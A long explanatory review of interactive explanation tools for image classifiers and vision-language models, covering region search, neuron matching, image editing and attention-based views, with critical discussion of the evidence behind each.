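# Interactive explanations of vision and multimodal models: choosing image regions, neurons and analyses

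## How image models are explained, and what interaction adds

An image model is a neural network that takes a picture as input and produces an output such as a species name, a diagnosis or an answer to a question. The computation in between uses millions of learned numbers that have no labels. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to show people what in the picture an output depended on. Most of its methods for images produce a static explanation, which is a fixed account of one output that the viewer cannot change or question. The content or display of an interactive explanation changes with what the user selects, edits or asks. *Human-XAI Interaction*, a review of 91 publications by Chromik and Butz, describes a group of systems based on the premise that a single explanation rarely gives people the understanding they want.

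### From photograph to prediction

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) ran a photograph of a blue jay through a classifier, a model that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. The classifier uses the image network of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The network divides the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes a 14 by 14 grid at CLIP's usual input size, and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers. Each layer then updates every list using the others. By the late layers, the numbers for a wing patch also carry information about the head, the branch and the sky, which is one reason to be careful when a method ties an output to a location.

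The grid of number lists at any layer is called the feature map. Each position in the lists corresponds to one neuron. For example, the 300th number at each of the 196 locations is the activation of neuron 300, which measures how strongly it responds to that part of the photograph. Often a neuron responds to several unrelated things, while a concept such as blue feathers is spread over many neurons. Convolutional networks, an older design, produce the same kind of grid by sliding small filters over the image instead of cutting it up.

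Near the end, the model condenses the feature map into one list of numbers for the whole photograph, called its embedding. The embeddings of similar images are close together, and in CLIP a photograph's embedding is also close to the embedding of a caption that fits it. The last step computes a score for each species, and the model predicts the species with the highest score. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) represents a convolutional classifier as two functions, *f* and *g*. The function *f* turns an image into a feature map of *h* × *w* locations with *d* numbers each, and *g* turns that feature map into a score for every class.

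A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts each patch's 768 numbers into a much longer list, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds the original numbers from it. In the work of Stevens and colleagues, the list has 24,576 entries. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and total activation, which pushes each entry, or feature, towards representing one concept. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal representation, so a researcher can turn it up or down.

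A vision-language model processes images and text together. In LLaVA, for example, an image encoder turns a photograph into vectors, a small connecting network converts these into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model answers a question such as "What bird is this?" Researchers can train sparse autoencoders on such models too, as *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) did with LLaVA.

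### Four explanations of the same bird

Four forms of explanation are commonly used to show why a classifier labeled an image "blue jay", for example, and each leaves some questions unanswered. Some of these gaps follow from how the methods work, and users reported others in *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022). The researchers interviewed 20 people who use Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds, and showed them different explanations of the same identifications. The researchers had no access to the app's model, so they made mock-ups of what such methods produce.

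A heatmap overlays colour on a photograph to show how much each location contributed to the model's output. Some methods calculate this from gradients, which measure how much the output score would change if the values at a location changed slightly. Others cover or blur parts of the image and record how the score changes. A red area over the jay's wing doesn't show whether the blue, the barring or the outline mattered. One Merlin user asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Many others found the heatmaps too coarse because they just coloured in the bird.

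Concept-based explanations give a score to each named concept, such as "blue feathers", "crest" or "long beak", and add the scores into a total for the species. The Merlin users generally liked this because birders describe birds by their parts. However, one user could not tell whether a score of 1.7 was good, and several found concepts such as "white body" too general because birders use more specific terms, such as "wingbar" and "rump". The list also doesn't show where each concept appears in the photograph. Two participants asked whether the model recognises these concepts first and computes the species from them, or whether a separate method supplies the concepts afterwards. Both designs exist, and a reader cannot tell from the list which one was used.

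Prototype-part models explain a classification by the resemblance between parts of the image and parts of training images. In the network from *This Looks Like That* (2018), each prototype is the internal representation of a typical part of some training bird. The network compares each prototype with every location of a new photograph's feature map, keeps the best match, and predicts the species from the resulting similarity scores. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a bird identified as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like the prototypical ones for that species. Most of the Merlin users preferred this form of explanation. It remains unclear, however, what the resemblance consists of. A prototype that shows a red throat could represent the colour, the throat, or the edge between throat and breast. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) displayed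 several matching patches instead of one and found that the red throat might be only part of what the prototype represents.

A counterfactual is a changed input together with the change in output that it causes. It answers a contrastive question, such as why the model's output was "blue jay" and not "cardinal". Goyal and colleagues take a second photograph that the model assigns to the other species and copy cells of its feature map into the first:

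$f(I^*) = (1-a)\circ f(I) + a\circ P f(I')$

Here *I* is the first photograph, *I′* is the second, *a* has ones at the cells to replace, and *P* determines which cell of the second photograph goes where. The aim is to flip the prediction with as few replacements as possible. One procedure tries every pair of cells, keeps the swap that raises the other species' score most, and repeats until the prediction changes. On a 16 by 16 grid, the first swap takes 65,536 trials. In the opening example, which compares a crested auklet with a red-faced cormorant, the search picks out the beak, whereas a heatmap might also mark the crown and neck, which the two birds largely share.

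The method makes the exchange in the feature map, so it marks two regions but does not by itself produce a picture of the altered bird. The original procedure can also replace a head with a wing; *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) requires both regions to show the same body part. The result covers only one alternative species and one way of reaching it, both fixed before the viewer sees anything.

### Three complaints about static explanations

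*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) sorts the difficulties that earlier studies report into three groups. The first is information overload. Viewers of heatmaps want the extremes and find the intermediate colours distracting, concept lists can have as many entries as a dataset has annotated objects (1,197 in one case), and prototype explanations may need many regions. The second is that people struggle to connect pixels with meaning, whether by naming what is in a highlighted region or by finding a listed concept in the picture. The third is that people cannot explore explanations, so they cannot follow up when one shows which regions were important but not why.

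The evidence for overload and lack of exploration is uneven. Panigrahi and colleagues cite six works on overload, but at least two of them concern heatmaps of eye movements and displays of video-game play, not explanations of image models. For the lack of exploration, they rely mainly on the Merlin interviews. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) offers further support, though not specific to images, reporting that 24 of 26 practitioners disliked having no way to follow up on an explanation.

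In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) add a worry, arguably more serious than any of the three, that a heatmap can confirm what the viewer already expects. People expect a smile detector to depend on the mouth, and the heatmaps for one such detector coloured the mouth, so a viewer could easily have stopped investigating.

### What an interaction can change

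The most useful way to distinguish interactive systems is by what the user's action changes. The most limited kind changes only the display, leaving the model's computation and the importance scores as they were. In the mock-ups of Panigrahi and colleagues, for example, a slider hides concepts with low scores, and hovering over a heatmap shows the name of the nearest bird part. This can reduce overload and help users name what they see.

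A user who selects a region or a neuron asks a different question about the model. *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2022) presents a tool that would let a user draw around the jay's wing and find the regions of other photographs whose internal features are most similar. The photograph and the prediction stay the same, but the user learns which regions the model represents as alike. However, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that even if the images that strongly activate a feature form a coherent set, this may not establish that the feature influences the output.

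Editing the input directly tests what influences a model's output. Kirchler and colleagues let users alter a face with an image generator and watch the smile detector's score, which runs from −1 for "not smiling" to 1 for "smiling". With the mouth almost unchanged, darker skin moved the score towards "not smiling" and more makeup moved it towards "smiling". The heatmaps had suggested neither effect. An edit can isolate the influence of one feature only if it leaves the others unchanged. The team concedes that skin tone and lighting are hard to separate in a photograph, and an automatic "makeup" edit that they tried for comparison also altered the shape of the face.

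The user can also change the model's computation instead of the photograph. Stevens and colleagues selected the blue jay's wing, found a sparse autoencoder feature whose example images all showed blue feathers, and suppressed it. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers. Raising or lowering a feature and running the model again is called steering. A related technique changes the attention map, the weights that a model places on image locations while it computes an answer. The user marks a region, and the model runs again with more weight there. These interventions test cause and effect inside the model, but they can produce internal states that no real photograph would, so a feature that has a strong effect when steered may have little effect on the model's output for ordinary photographs.

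Other authors use different categories. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates inspecting an explanation from correcting it, and Chromik and Butz distinguish dialogue, which does not change the system's behaviour, from control, which adjusts it. Steering falls between the two because it changes the output for one run but not the trained model.

### Kinds of evidence, and four outcomes

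Claims about these tools rest on very different kinds of evidence. In a demonstration, the builders work through examples they chose themselves, such as the smile detector. That example shows that editing can expose a dependence that heatmaps miss, at least for those faces, but not how often this happens or whether an ordinary user would think of trying the right edit. Ulrich and Fong describe their own tool as qualitative and advise researchers to pair it with quantitative analysis.

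Observation and interviews show what people attempt, where they get stuck and what they would like. Panigrahi and colleagues watched 24 people use each explanation for about two minutes, and left measuring performance to later experiments. Ratings express opinions as numbers, which makes versions of a tool easier to compare, but they still measure only opinions. In a controlled experiment, people work with different versions under otherwise equal conditions, usually with random assignment or in random order, and the researchers measure what they do. This can show that the explanation caused a difference for the task, model and people in the experiment.

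Studies with people are rare in this field. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128 (0.7%) had run one. They filtered by keyword, so they may have missed some, though hardly enough to make such studies common. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* covers 48 user studies of interactive explanations. In these studies, interaction improved perceived usefulness and the joint performance of person and model, but it took more time and had conflicting effects on overconfidence.

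A person can like a tool, trust the model, understand the model, or decide correctly with its help, and none of these guarantees another, so it matters which one a study measured. Researchers usually measure liking and trust with questionnaires. More trust is an improvement only where it is warranted, and accepting the model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict the model's output on new cases. However, in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) note that few evaluations of interactive systems measure understanding objectively and that many measure satisfaction. Decision accuracy is the share of the user's final decisions that are correct, and it can be higher or lower than the model's own accuracy.

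Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, measured satisfaction and understanding separately in a task without images. They had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension, with useful explanations, explanations that added no information, or none. People rated both kinds of explanation as equally satisfying. On a later test without help, those who had received the useful explanations earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than either other group.

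In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people can prefer and trust an explanation that leads them to worse decisions. Participants looked at photographs of food and judged whether each plate exceeded a given percentage of fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. The advice came with either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised or four photographs of similar plates. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the list and 65% trusted it more. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the list and 63% with the similar plates.

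A test of understanding would not have shown this. When 183 other people predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own, they scored 64% with either explanation, and this time most preferred the similar plates. Eleven more people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, a standard way to observe users, and eight of them also preferred the similar plates. The team suspects that talking made them think harder than they otherwise would have, so observing them may have changed their behaviour.

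## Demonstrations: choosing an image region, a neuron or an edit

Suppose a classifier has labelled a chest X-ray "enlarged heart" and a doctor wants to know why. One kind of tool lets the doctor outline the heart and find regions of other X-rays that the model represents in a similar way. A second kind shows which neurons respond to the outlined region. A third lets the doctor edit the image and see how the classifier's score changes. Most of the evidence for all three comes from demonstrations by the people who built them.

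### Searching for similar regions

With Ulrich and Fong's Visual Feature Search, the user chooses a model, one of its layers and a collection of images, then draws a freehand outline on a photograph. The tool shrinks the drawing to the height and width of the layer's feature map, which gives a mask *m* with a value between 0 and 1 at each location. It then multiplies the feature map by the mask, so that only the numbers inside the outline remain:

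$z_{ijk} = f_l(q)_{ijk} \cdot m_{ij}$

Here $f_l(q)$ is the feature map of photograph *q* at layer *l*, *i* and *j* give the location, and *k* is the neuron. The tool cuts away the empty margin and writes out the remaining numbers as one long list, the query vector. Next it slides the same mask over the feature map of every stored image and turns each position into a list of the same length. Finally it ranks all these positions by their cosine similarity to the query:

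$\cos(\vec{q}, \vec{d}) = \dfrac{\vec{q} \cdot \vec{d}}{|\vec{q}|\,|\vec{d}|}$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors makes the result 1 when their entries have the same proportions.

In a small example, the outline covers two neighbouring cells with only two numbers each, 3 and 0 on the left and 1 and 2 on the right. The query vector is then (3, 0, 1, 2), and three regions of other images might compare with it as follows.

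| Region | Numbers | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0, 2, 4) | 28 / (√14 × √56) | 1.00 |
| B | (2, 1, 1, 2) | 11 / (√14 × √10) | 0.93 |
| C | (1, 2, 3, 0) | 6 / (√14 × √14) | 0.43 |

Region A gets a perfect score even though its activations are twice as strong as the query's, because cosine similarity compares patterns and ignores overall strength. Region C comes last because it contains the same two cells as the query in the opposite order. The search therefore depends on how things are arranged inside the outline, so a bird facing left may be a poor match for the same bird facing right.

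In a real convolutional network such as the widely used ResNet-50, the last layers' feature maps have only 7 by 7 cells at the usual input size, with 2,048 numbers in each. A careful outline around a small object therefore shrinks to one or two cells. The tool computes the collection's feature maps once and stores them. It also replaces the sliding comparison with a convolution, which a graphics processor can compute at many positions at once. A search through 50,000 images took 0.26 seconds on average, so a user can try one outline after another.

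In one of their demonstrations, Ulrich and Fong took an X-ray in which a classifier had correctly detected an enlarged heart, and outlined the heart. The closest matches were the hearts of other patients with the condition. When they outlined the right lung instead, the closest matches came from patients with a mixture of diagnoses. Across the whole dataset, patients with an enlarged heart tended to score higher than patients without one when the heart was the query, but the two groups had virtually identical scores when the lung was the query. The contrast between the two searches is clear only in these scores, because the matches on screen differ only slightly.

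Ulrich and Fong conclude that the diagnosis is correlated specifically with the heart region. The comparison supports no stronger conclusion, because enlarged hearts look alike and a layer that represents shape would place them close together whether or not the rest of the network used that information. The demonstration also uses only one patient and one comparison region.

Ulrich and Fong examined a classifier for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Each camera has its own background, so the model is useful at a new site only if its features for an animal carry over. When they outlined an animal, regions from other cameras had similarity scores of around 0.9, but when they outlined a patch of background, only photographs from the same camera scored above 0.7. They read this as support for an earlier finding that the model generalises fairly well.

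The supplement to their paper contains a less clear example, a cow that the model misclassified as a horse. The best match from the same camera scored 0.96, while the best matches from other cameras scored 0.94 and 0.93 and showed horses. This helps someone investigating the error see that the model represents this cow much as it represents horses. However, Ulrich and Fong also take the scores of 0.94 and 0.93 as a sign that the cow's features carry over less well, although 0.9 had counted as high for other animals. The same similarity score can mean different things for different queries, and a user who runs a single search has no scores from other queries to compare it with.

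The best-controlled demonstration compares a classifier before and after an edit to its weights. Other researchers had found that the network VGG16 typically labelled vehicles on snow as snowmobiles or snowplows, and had edited it to process snow as if it were asphalt. Ulrich and Fong outlined the snowy ground in a photograph and searched with both versions. The original returned snowmobiles and snowplows, and the edited version returned asphalt and several cars. With a photograph of a scooter on snow, none of the original's top results contained a car or scooter, whereas four of the edited version's top five contained cars. Both versions were given the same photograph and outline, so the edit must have caused the difference. The results show a change in how the model represents the ground, but only an accuracy test could show whether it now labels vehicles on snow correctly.

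The tool can also help users study the effects of a model's training. Ulrich and Fong searched with a network trained on PASS, a dataset without human faces or bodies, and the network still matched an outlined face to other faces. The result was weaker in a second example, where several of the returned regions contained no face, although two of those images had a face elsewhere.

### Finding the neurons that respond to a region

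Region search compares all the neurons in a layer together, so it does not show which neurons made two regions similar. Lu and Perer (2022), in *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning*, use the same kind of drawing to pick out individual neurons. They trained a VGG16 network on 9,420 square patches of mammograms. Half came from areas radiologists had marked as suspicious, and half from patients with benign findings or none. Given one patch of each kind, the network scores the suspicious one higher about 94% of the time.

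In their interface, a radiologist opens a mammogram and sees the patches that the network considers potentially malignant. For a selected patch, the system shows the activation map of the neuron that responded most strongly. (An activation map here marks the places where a neuron's activation is in the top 1% of its values across the whole image set.) If the radiologist thinks that something else in the patch matters, they can draw around it. The system then compares the drawing with the activation maps of all the neurons in the last convolutional layer, using a measure called intersection over union:

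$\text{IoU} = \dfrac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$

*A* is the drawn region and *B* is the neuron's activation map. Suppose the drawing covers 20 cells, the map covers 15, and they share 9. Together they cover 20 + 15 − 9 = 26 cells, so the overlap is 9/26, or about 0.35. This is above the system's threshold of 0.2, so the neuron counts as a match.

The measure penalises differences in size as well as position. A neuron whose map covers only 3 cells, all inside the 20-cell drawing, scores 3/20, or 0.15, and misses the threshold even though it responds nowhere else in the patch. If the radiologist drew a tighter outline of 6 cells that still included those 3 cells, the neuron would score 3/6, or 0.5. Two radiologists interested in the same lump could therefore get different neurons because one drew a larger outline.

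The matching neurons appear as enlarged dots in a scatter plot of all the neurons in the layer. To place the dots, the system records each neuron's highest activation on every image in a test set and reduces these values to two coordinates per neuron. Neurons that respond strongly to the same images tend to end up close together. The radiologist can click on a dot to see the images that activate the neuron most, and can give several neurons a shared label if they seem to detect the same thing. An earlier system, DeepMiner, needed radiologists to label a model's neurons before anyone could use it, whereas Lu and Perer want the labels to accumulate during ordinary work.

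Once some neurons have labels, the system can draw two bar charts for a new image, each with one bar per label. The first shows how strongly the neurons with each label respond, as an average of their highest activations. The second shows the average overlap between these neurons' activation maps and a region that the radiologist draws on the image. If the image contains calcium deposits, for example, the bar for that label should be the tallest in both charts.

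Lu and Perer base the query on a key hypothesis, that neurons with similar meanings tend to have similar activation maps on a given image. But the system needs the converse, that neurons with similar maps have similar meanings, which does not follow. One neuron might respond to masses, another to bright tissue and a third to curved edges, and all three could match a drawing around the same bright, round mass. With hundreds of neurons in the layer, some of their maps will probably overlap almost any drawing by chance.

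Lu and Perer adapted Network Dissection, a 2017 method that labels neurons automatically by comparing their activation maps with images in which people have already marked objects, textures and colours. In MIT CSAIL's published results for the first layer of one network, only 13 of 96 neurons reach the overlap cut-off of 0.04, and the highest score is 0.11, for one neuron labelled "veined" and another labelled "red". The mammography system's threshold is higher, at 0.2, but a neuron only has to match one drawing on a single image. Network Dissection calculates overlap across a whole dataset, so a neuron has to match the concept in many images, which is much harder.

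The test of what a neuron detects is therefore the images behind each dot, and the overlap only helps decide which dots to inspect. The test depends on the radiologist recognising a common theme in a handful of patches, and experiments with other models have examined how well people do this. Some neurons may have no common theme. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that 193 of the 512 neurons in one layer of a VGG network trained on everyday photographs were not interpretable.

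Any mistake in the labels carries over to the bar charts. The radiologist labels certain neurons that overlap one drawing, and the second chart measures how much the same neurons overlap another drawing. If the neurons labelled "mass" actually respond to bright tissue, the "mass" bar will be tall whenever the radiologist outlines something bright. Neither chart measures whether the labelled neurons raised the network's estimate of malignancy.

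Lu and Perer describe how a radiologist could use the system but do not report that any did. They acknowledge that it has not been extensively evaluated, and consider it critical to find out whether users feel that the model's decisions have become more transparent. Even if users did feel this, it would not show that they understood the model or read mammograms more accurately. Lu and Perer also suggest training a second model to recognise the finer categories directly, which might make the neuron labels unnecessary.

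### From neuron catalogues to ChannelExplorer

Network Dissection was one of several tools that let researchers browse a network's neurons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined pictures of what neurons respond to with displays of where in a photograph they respond. The activation atlas (2019) takes the activations at one random location in each of a million images, arranges them on a map by similarity, and generates a picture for each area of the map, as Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains. Olah's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports that one classifier had picked up on noodles, which were correlated with the right answer but did not cause it. OpenAI's Microscope (2020) had a linkable page for every neuron in a small set of well-known vision models, so a researcher who described a neuron as a car detector could send others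 straight to it. Its displays included generated pictures, the images that activate each neuron most, and plots of responses to artificial images (InfoQ, 2020). Summit (2020) traced the neurons that respond to each class from layer to layer, and NeuroCartography grouped neurons that detect similar concepts. Network Dissection's listings were still online in May 2026, and the activation atlas article in August 2026. It is uncertain whether Microscope still runs, but individuals have built newer browsers for InceptionV1, one of the networks it covered. Shin's *Feature Visualization* shows more than 1,500 of InceptionV1's neurons and outputs. Another browser, with pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, notes that its pictures are evidence, not definitive labels.

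*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2026), the most recent tool in this line, covers whole classes of images instead of one neuron or region at a time. It is meant to show in which layers a network separates two classes and in which it confuses them. The tool reduces each neuron's response to an image to one number, which measures how strongly the neuron responded but not where. Each layer then has three displays. A scatter plot places images with similar responses close together. A grid of similarities uses the overlap formula again, this time with sets of neurons, dividing the number highly active for both of two images by the number highly active for at least one. In one example, the two images share 193 of 1,364 neurons, a similarity of 0.14. A coloured table has a row for each neuron and a column for each image, and a neuron that responds to only one class shows up in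 it as a stripe.

The most convincing use case is finding errors in the training data. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues loaded 50 images from the class "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, and saw a small group far from the rest in the later layers. The images in this group showed tigers. Anyone can check this by looking at the photographs, so the result doesn't depend on interpreting the neurons correctly. The class "ox" also split into two groups, musk oxen and bulls. The team made new classes from this split and a similar one among bison, then retrained the last layer with 1,002 classes instead of 1,000 without losing accuracy.

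They also tested whether the neurons at the bottom of the coloured table, which respond to all classes alike, contribute little to the output. Removing up to 74% of the neurons in a late layer of the InceptionV3 network only changed its average precision on 50,000 images from 0.500 to 0.498. Like steering, removing neurons changes the model's computation, so the result is evidence about cause and effect. It is weaker evidence that the display helps people choose which neurons to remove. Two standard automatic methods removed 40% of the weights from a different network and reached a similar precision of 0.501. Removing neurons at random from the same InceptionV3 layer would be a more direct comparison.

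The same problem affects the user evaluation. The participants were nine graduate students who had taken a deep learning course, four of whom worked in the field, though the abstract calls them expert users. In one task they picked out neurons that seemed to respond wrongly, and all of them chose from the bottom half of the table. The researchers removed these neurons and the model performed as before. Since the layer can lose most of its neurons without harm, many other choices would probably have passed this test too. In another task, all nine identified white sharks and tiger sharks as the most easily confused pair of classes, which suggests that people can read the display consistently. Nobody did the tasks with a different tool, so the study can't show whether ChannelExplorer works better than the alternatives.

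Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Users need a solid understanding of neural networks, and the tool shows them places worth investigating but doesn't diagnose the fault. A neuron that contributes little for the selected classes may matter for others. The displays work best for layers whose output still has the form of an image, so they are less suitable for transformers such as the CLIP network from the blue jay example. The software is open source, and a static demonstration is available online.

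### Editing the image to test a hypothesis

Editing the photograph tests cause and effect, which region search and the overlap query do not. The simplest edit is to cover something up. In *Interaction as Explanation*, Yun (2024) presents a web page where users paint over the parts of a photograph they think are irrelevant. The page removes the painted areas, runs ResNet-50 on what remains, and shows the new label and the model's confidence in it. Users can then add or erase paint and try again. Yun tried this with five photographs, masking each in two ways.

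| Photograph | Visible the first time | Output | Visible the second time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | Whole dog | Golden retriever, 0.49 | Face only | Labrador retriever, 0.83 |
| Soccer ball | Ball | Soccer ball, 0.94 | Ball and the leg touching it | Soccer ball, 0.86 |
| Coffee mug | Mug | Coffee mug, 0.74 | Mug without its handle | Pill bottle, 0.44 |
| Bakery | Shelves | Tobacco shop, 0.08 | Shelves, a person and part of the interior | Bakery, 0.46 |
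| Cinema | Screen and stage | Spotlight, 0.14 | Screen, stage and some seats | Cinema, 0.32 |

The clearest case is the mug, where confidence rose when Yun covered the background and the label changed when he also covered the handle. He takes this as evidence that the handle strongly influences the output. This is plausible, but the painted patch also gives the mug a new outline, and few of the network's training photographs would have contained anything like it. Covering an equally large part of the mug's body would help show whether the handle itself made the difference. The bakery and the cinema show that the importance of one part can depend on what else is visible, since the network recognised neither place from its most typical element alone.

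Yun did not test the page with users, and he considers such a study essential for finding out whether it improves their understanding. Users must also guess which parts of the image might matter in order to choose what to paint over. In the medical use he imagines, a doctor or patient would cover a suspected tumour and see whether the diagnosis changed. This would not reveal that the model relied on something elsewhere in the image unless the user thought to cover that too.

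Covering part of an image can only remove things, but an image generator can change them, such as by making a face older or turning a white petal orange. Kirchler and colleagues, whose smile detector turned out to depend on skin tone and makeup, use the generator StyleGAN2. It produces a photograph from lists of numbers called styles, one for each of its layers. For a real photograph, the system first searches for a style that reproduces it as closely as possible. The user chooses reference images and mixes their styles into some of the layers. The system generates the altered photographs, runs the classifier on each, and sorts them by score.

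Large images need up to 18 styles, so the interface lets users adjust neighbouring layers as a group. The results also depend heavily on the reference images, which should resemble the original in everything the user wants to hold constant and differ in the feature under test. To study makeup, for example, the user would look for faces of a similar age, at a similar angle, with more or less makeup.

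The effects on the smile detector varied from face to face. Changing the skin tone clearly moved the score for three of the five faces the team shows and made little difference for the other two. Adding makeup pushed the score towards "smiling" in two cases and away from it in a third. Closing an open mouth barely lowered the score, although the heatmaps had suggested it would matter a great deal. Adding a slight smile to another face did flip the prediction. So a user who edited only one face could easily draw a wrong general conclusion about skin tone or makeup.

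In tests of a model that estimates age, removing glasses had only a minor effect, and changing the skin tone had no consistent effect. Grey hair raised one person's estimated age considerably, as expected, but clothing colour and lighting also noticeably affected the estimate in some images. Static heatmaps for the same faces were mostly inconclusive, with importance spread over the whole image.

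A classifier that distinguishes oxeye daisies from Californian poppies best illustrates why it helps to keep editing. The first few edits suggest that colour determines the label, because the classifier labels daisy-shaped flowers as poppies when their colours change. But in later edits, it labels a flower with a daisy's white petals and yellow centre as a poppy when its shape resembles one, and labels another flower as a daisy although its colours are closer to a poppy's. It is only moderately confident in both cases. A fixed set of examples could have stopped after the colour changes, leaving the viewer to conclude that colour alone determines the label.

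Unlike painting, these edits can change other parts of the picture. In the most striking smile example, the darker face also has darker hair and slightly larger eyes, and the team concedes that the eyes may have influenced the score. The method needs a generator trained on at least several thousand images, and works best with standardised pictures such as cropped faces or medical scans. Kirchler and colleagues add that a biased training set will probably make the edits worse for underrepresented groups. This is a serious limitation for a tool meant to expose bias, since these groups are the most likely to be harmed by it and the edits may be least reliable for them.

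The published pictures don't show how many other edits the team tried. With enough attempts, a user will probably find an edit that moves the score. A program could repeat automatic edits across thousands of faces and average the results, but the edits' side effects make such averages hard to interpret. People can inspect each edit they make by hand and reject the bad ones, but they can only make a few. They may also stop as soon as a result matches their expectations, and Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias can persist in interactive explanations.

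## Demonstrations: tools for models that take both images and text

A classifier's output is one label, so one heatmap can cover all of it. A vision-language model such as LLaVA produces a sentence, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). For each token, the model calculates how probable every entry in its vocabulary is, given the image *I*, the question *x* and the tokens it has already produced. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

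$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid I, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid I, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$

Each step can depend on different things, so each needs its own explanation. Suppose a user shows LLaVA a photograph of a man and asks "What color is the man's shirt?", and the model answers "The man's shirt is yellow." The first three words mostly repeat the question, so the model could produce them without the photograph. "Yellow" should come from the photograph, but it could come from patterns in the training data. A model trained on many sentences about yellow bananas could correctly call the banana in a picture yellow without using the picture.

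### Three views of one answer

*LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) uses the shirt question to present a tool for models of this kind. The user uploads a picture, can make simple edits to it, and asks questions in a chat window. The tool stores the model's attention weights while the model answers, then offers three views of the answer.

The first view shows the raw attention. In every layer, the model updates each token by mixing in information from others, and it does so through several attention heads, each with its own weights. A head compares the query vector $q_i$ of token *i* with the key vector $k_j$ of every available token *j*, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to combine the value vectors $v_j$:

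$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\dfrac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors. When the user chooses a layer and a head and selects "yellow", the tool colours the image patches by their weights. The user can also select patches and see how much weight each word of the answer places on them. The version of LLaVA in the paper has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there are 1,024 possible maps for "yellow" alone, and some will probably cover the shirt by chance.

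*VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Du and colleagues, 2022), the predecessor of LVLM-Interpret, helps users choose an attention head. It shows a grid with one cell per head, coloured by a statistic such as the average attention between words and image patches. One demonstration uses a film scene of a girl running towards a couple in a garden. For the head with the most attention between words and image, the map for "plants" covers the plants. Another statistic measures how well a head's map for a person matches that person's outline. Its average is above 0.5 in the middle and later layers and below 0.1 in the early ones. However, if a user picks a head because its map fits the outline, the map will look sensible whether or not the head influenced the answer. VL-InterpreT works from saved data for 100 examples, whereas LVLM-Interpret accepts the user's own pictures and questions.

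The second view, the relevancy map, combines the layers into one map per word. It adapts a 2021 method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the score for "yellow" with respect to that weight, keeps the positive results, averages them over the heads and carries them back layer by layer to the input. LVLM-Interpret arranges the patches' scores in a grid and enlarges it to the size of the picture. The question's words also get scores, so the user can compare the influence of text and image.

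The third view is a causal graph, which should identify the patches that would change the answer if the user masked them. The tool takes the 50 patches with the highest attention weights for "yellow" and uses the last layer's attention matrix to find which are directly connected to the word. If a shirt patch and a wall patch are both associated with "yellow", but the wall patch adds no information once the shirt patch is known, the method removes the direct link between the wall patch and the word. The result is a tree with "yellow" at its root. The method searches outwards from the root for the smallest set of patches that explains the word, and the user can enlarge or shrink this set.

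In a case study, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues tested LLaVA on pictures from a benchmark on which such models often fail. When asked about a picture of a garbage truck, LLaVA answered that the truck's door was open or closed depending on how the question was worded. The relevancy scores for "open" and "closed" were higher for the text than for the image. Another picture showed a shirt. Rewording the question did not change LLaVA's answer, but recolouring the shirt purple or green changed the answer to match, and the relevancy scores were higher for the image. The team concludes that LLaVA is easier to manipulate when the image has low relevancy.

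That conclusion rests on very few examples, and confirming it would require a count over the whole benchmark. The best evidence in the case study comes from comparing answers, which a user could do in an ordinary chat window. With the relevancy scores, a user could also spot a possible problem in a single answer before trying a second wording. The paper reports no test with users.

### Changing the meaning of the picture or the text

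*Interactive Semantic Interventions for VLMs* presents a tool for making such comparisons systematically. It is meant for researchers and people who work with vision-language models. Users can alter the image, draw shapes or write labels on it, and rewrite the accompanying text. For each version, the tool shows how much the image and the text contributed and how uncertain the model was.

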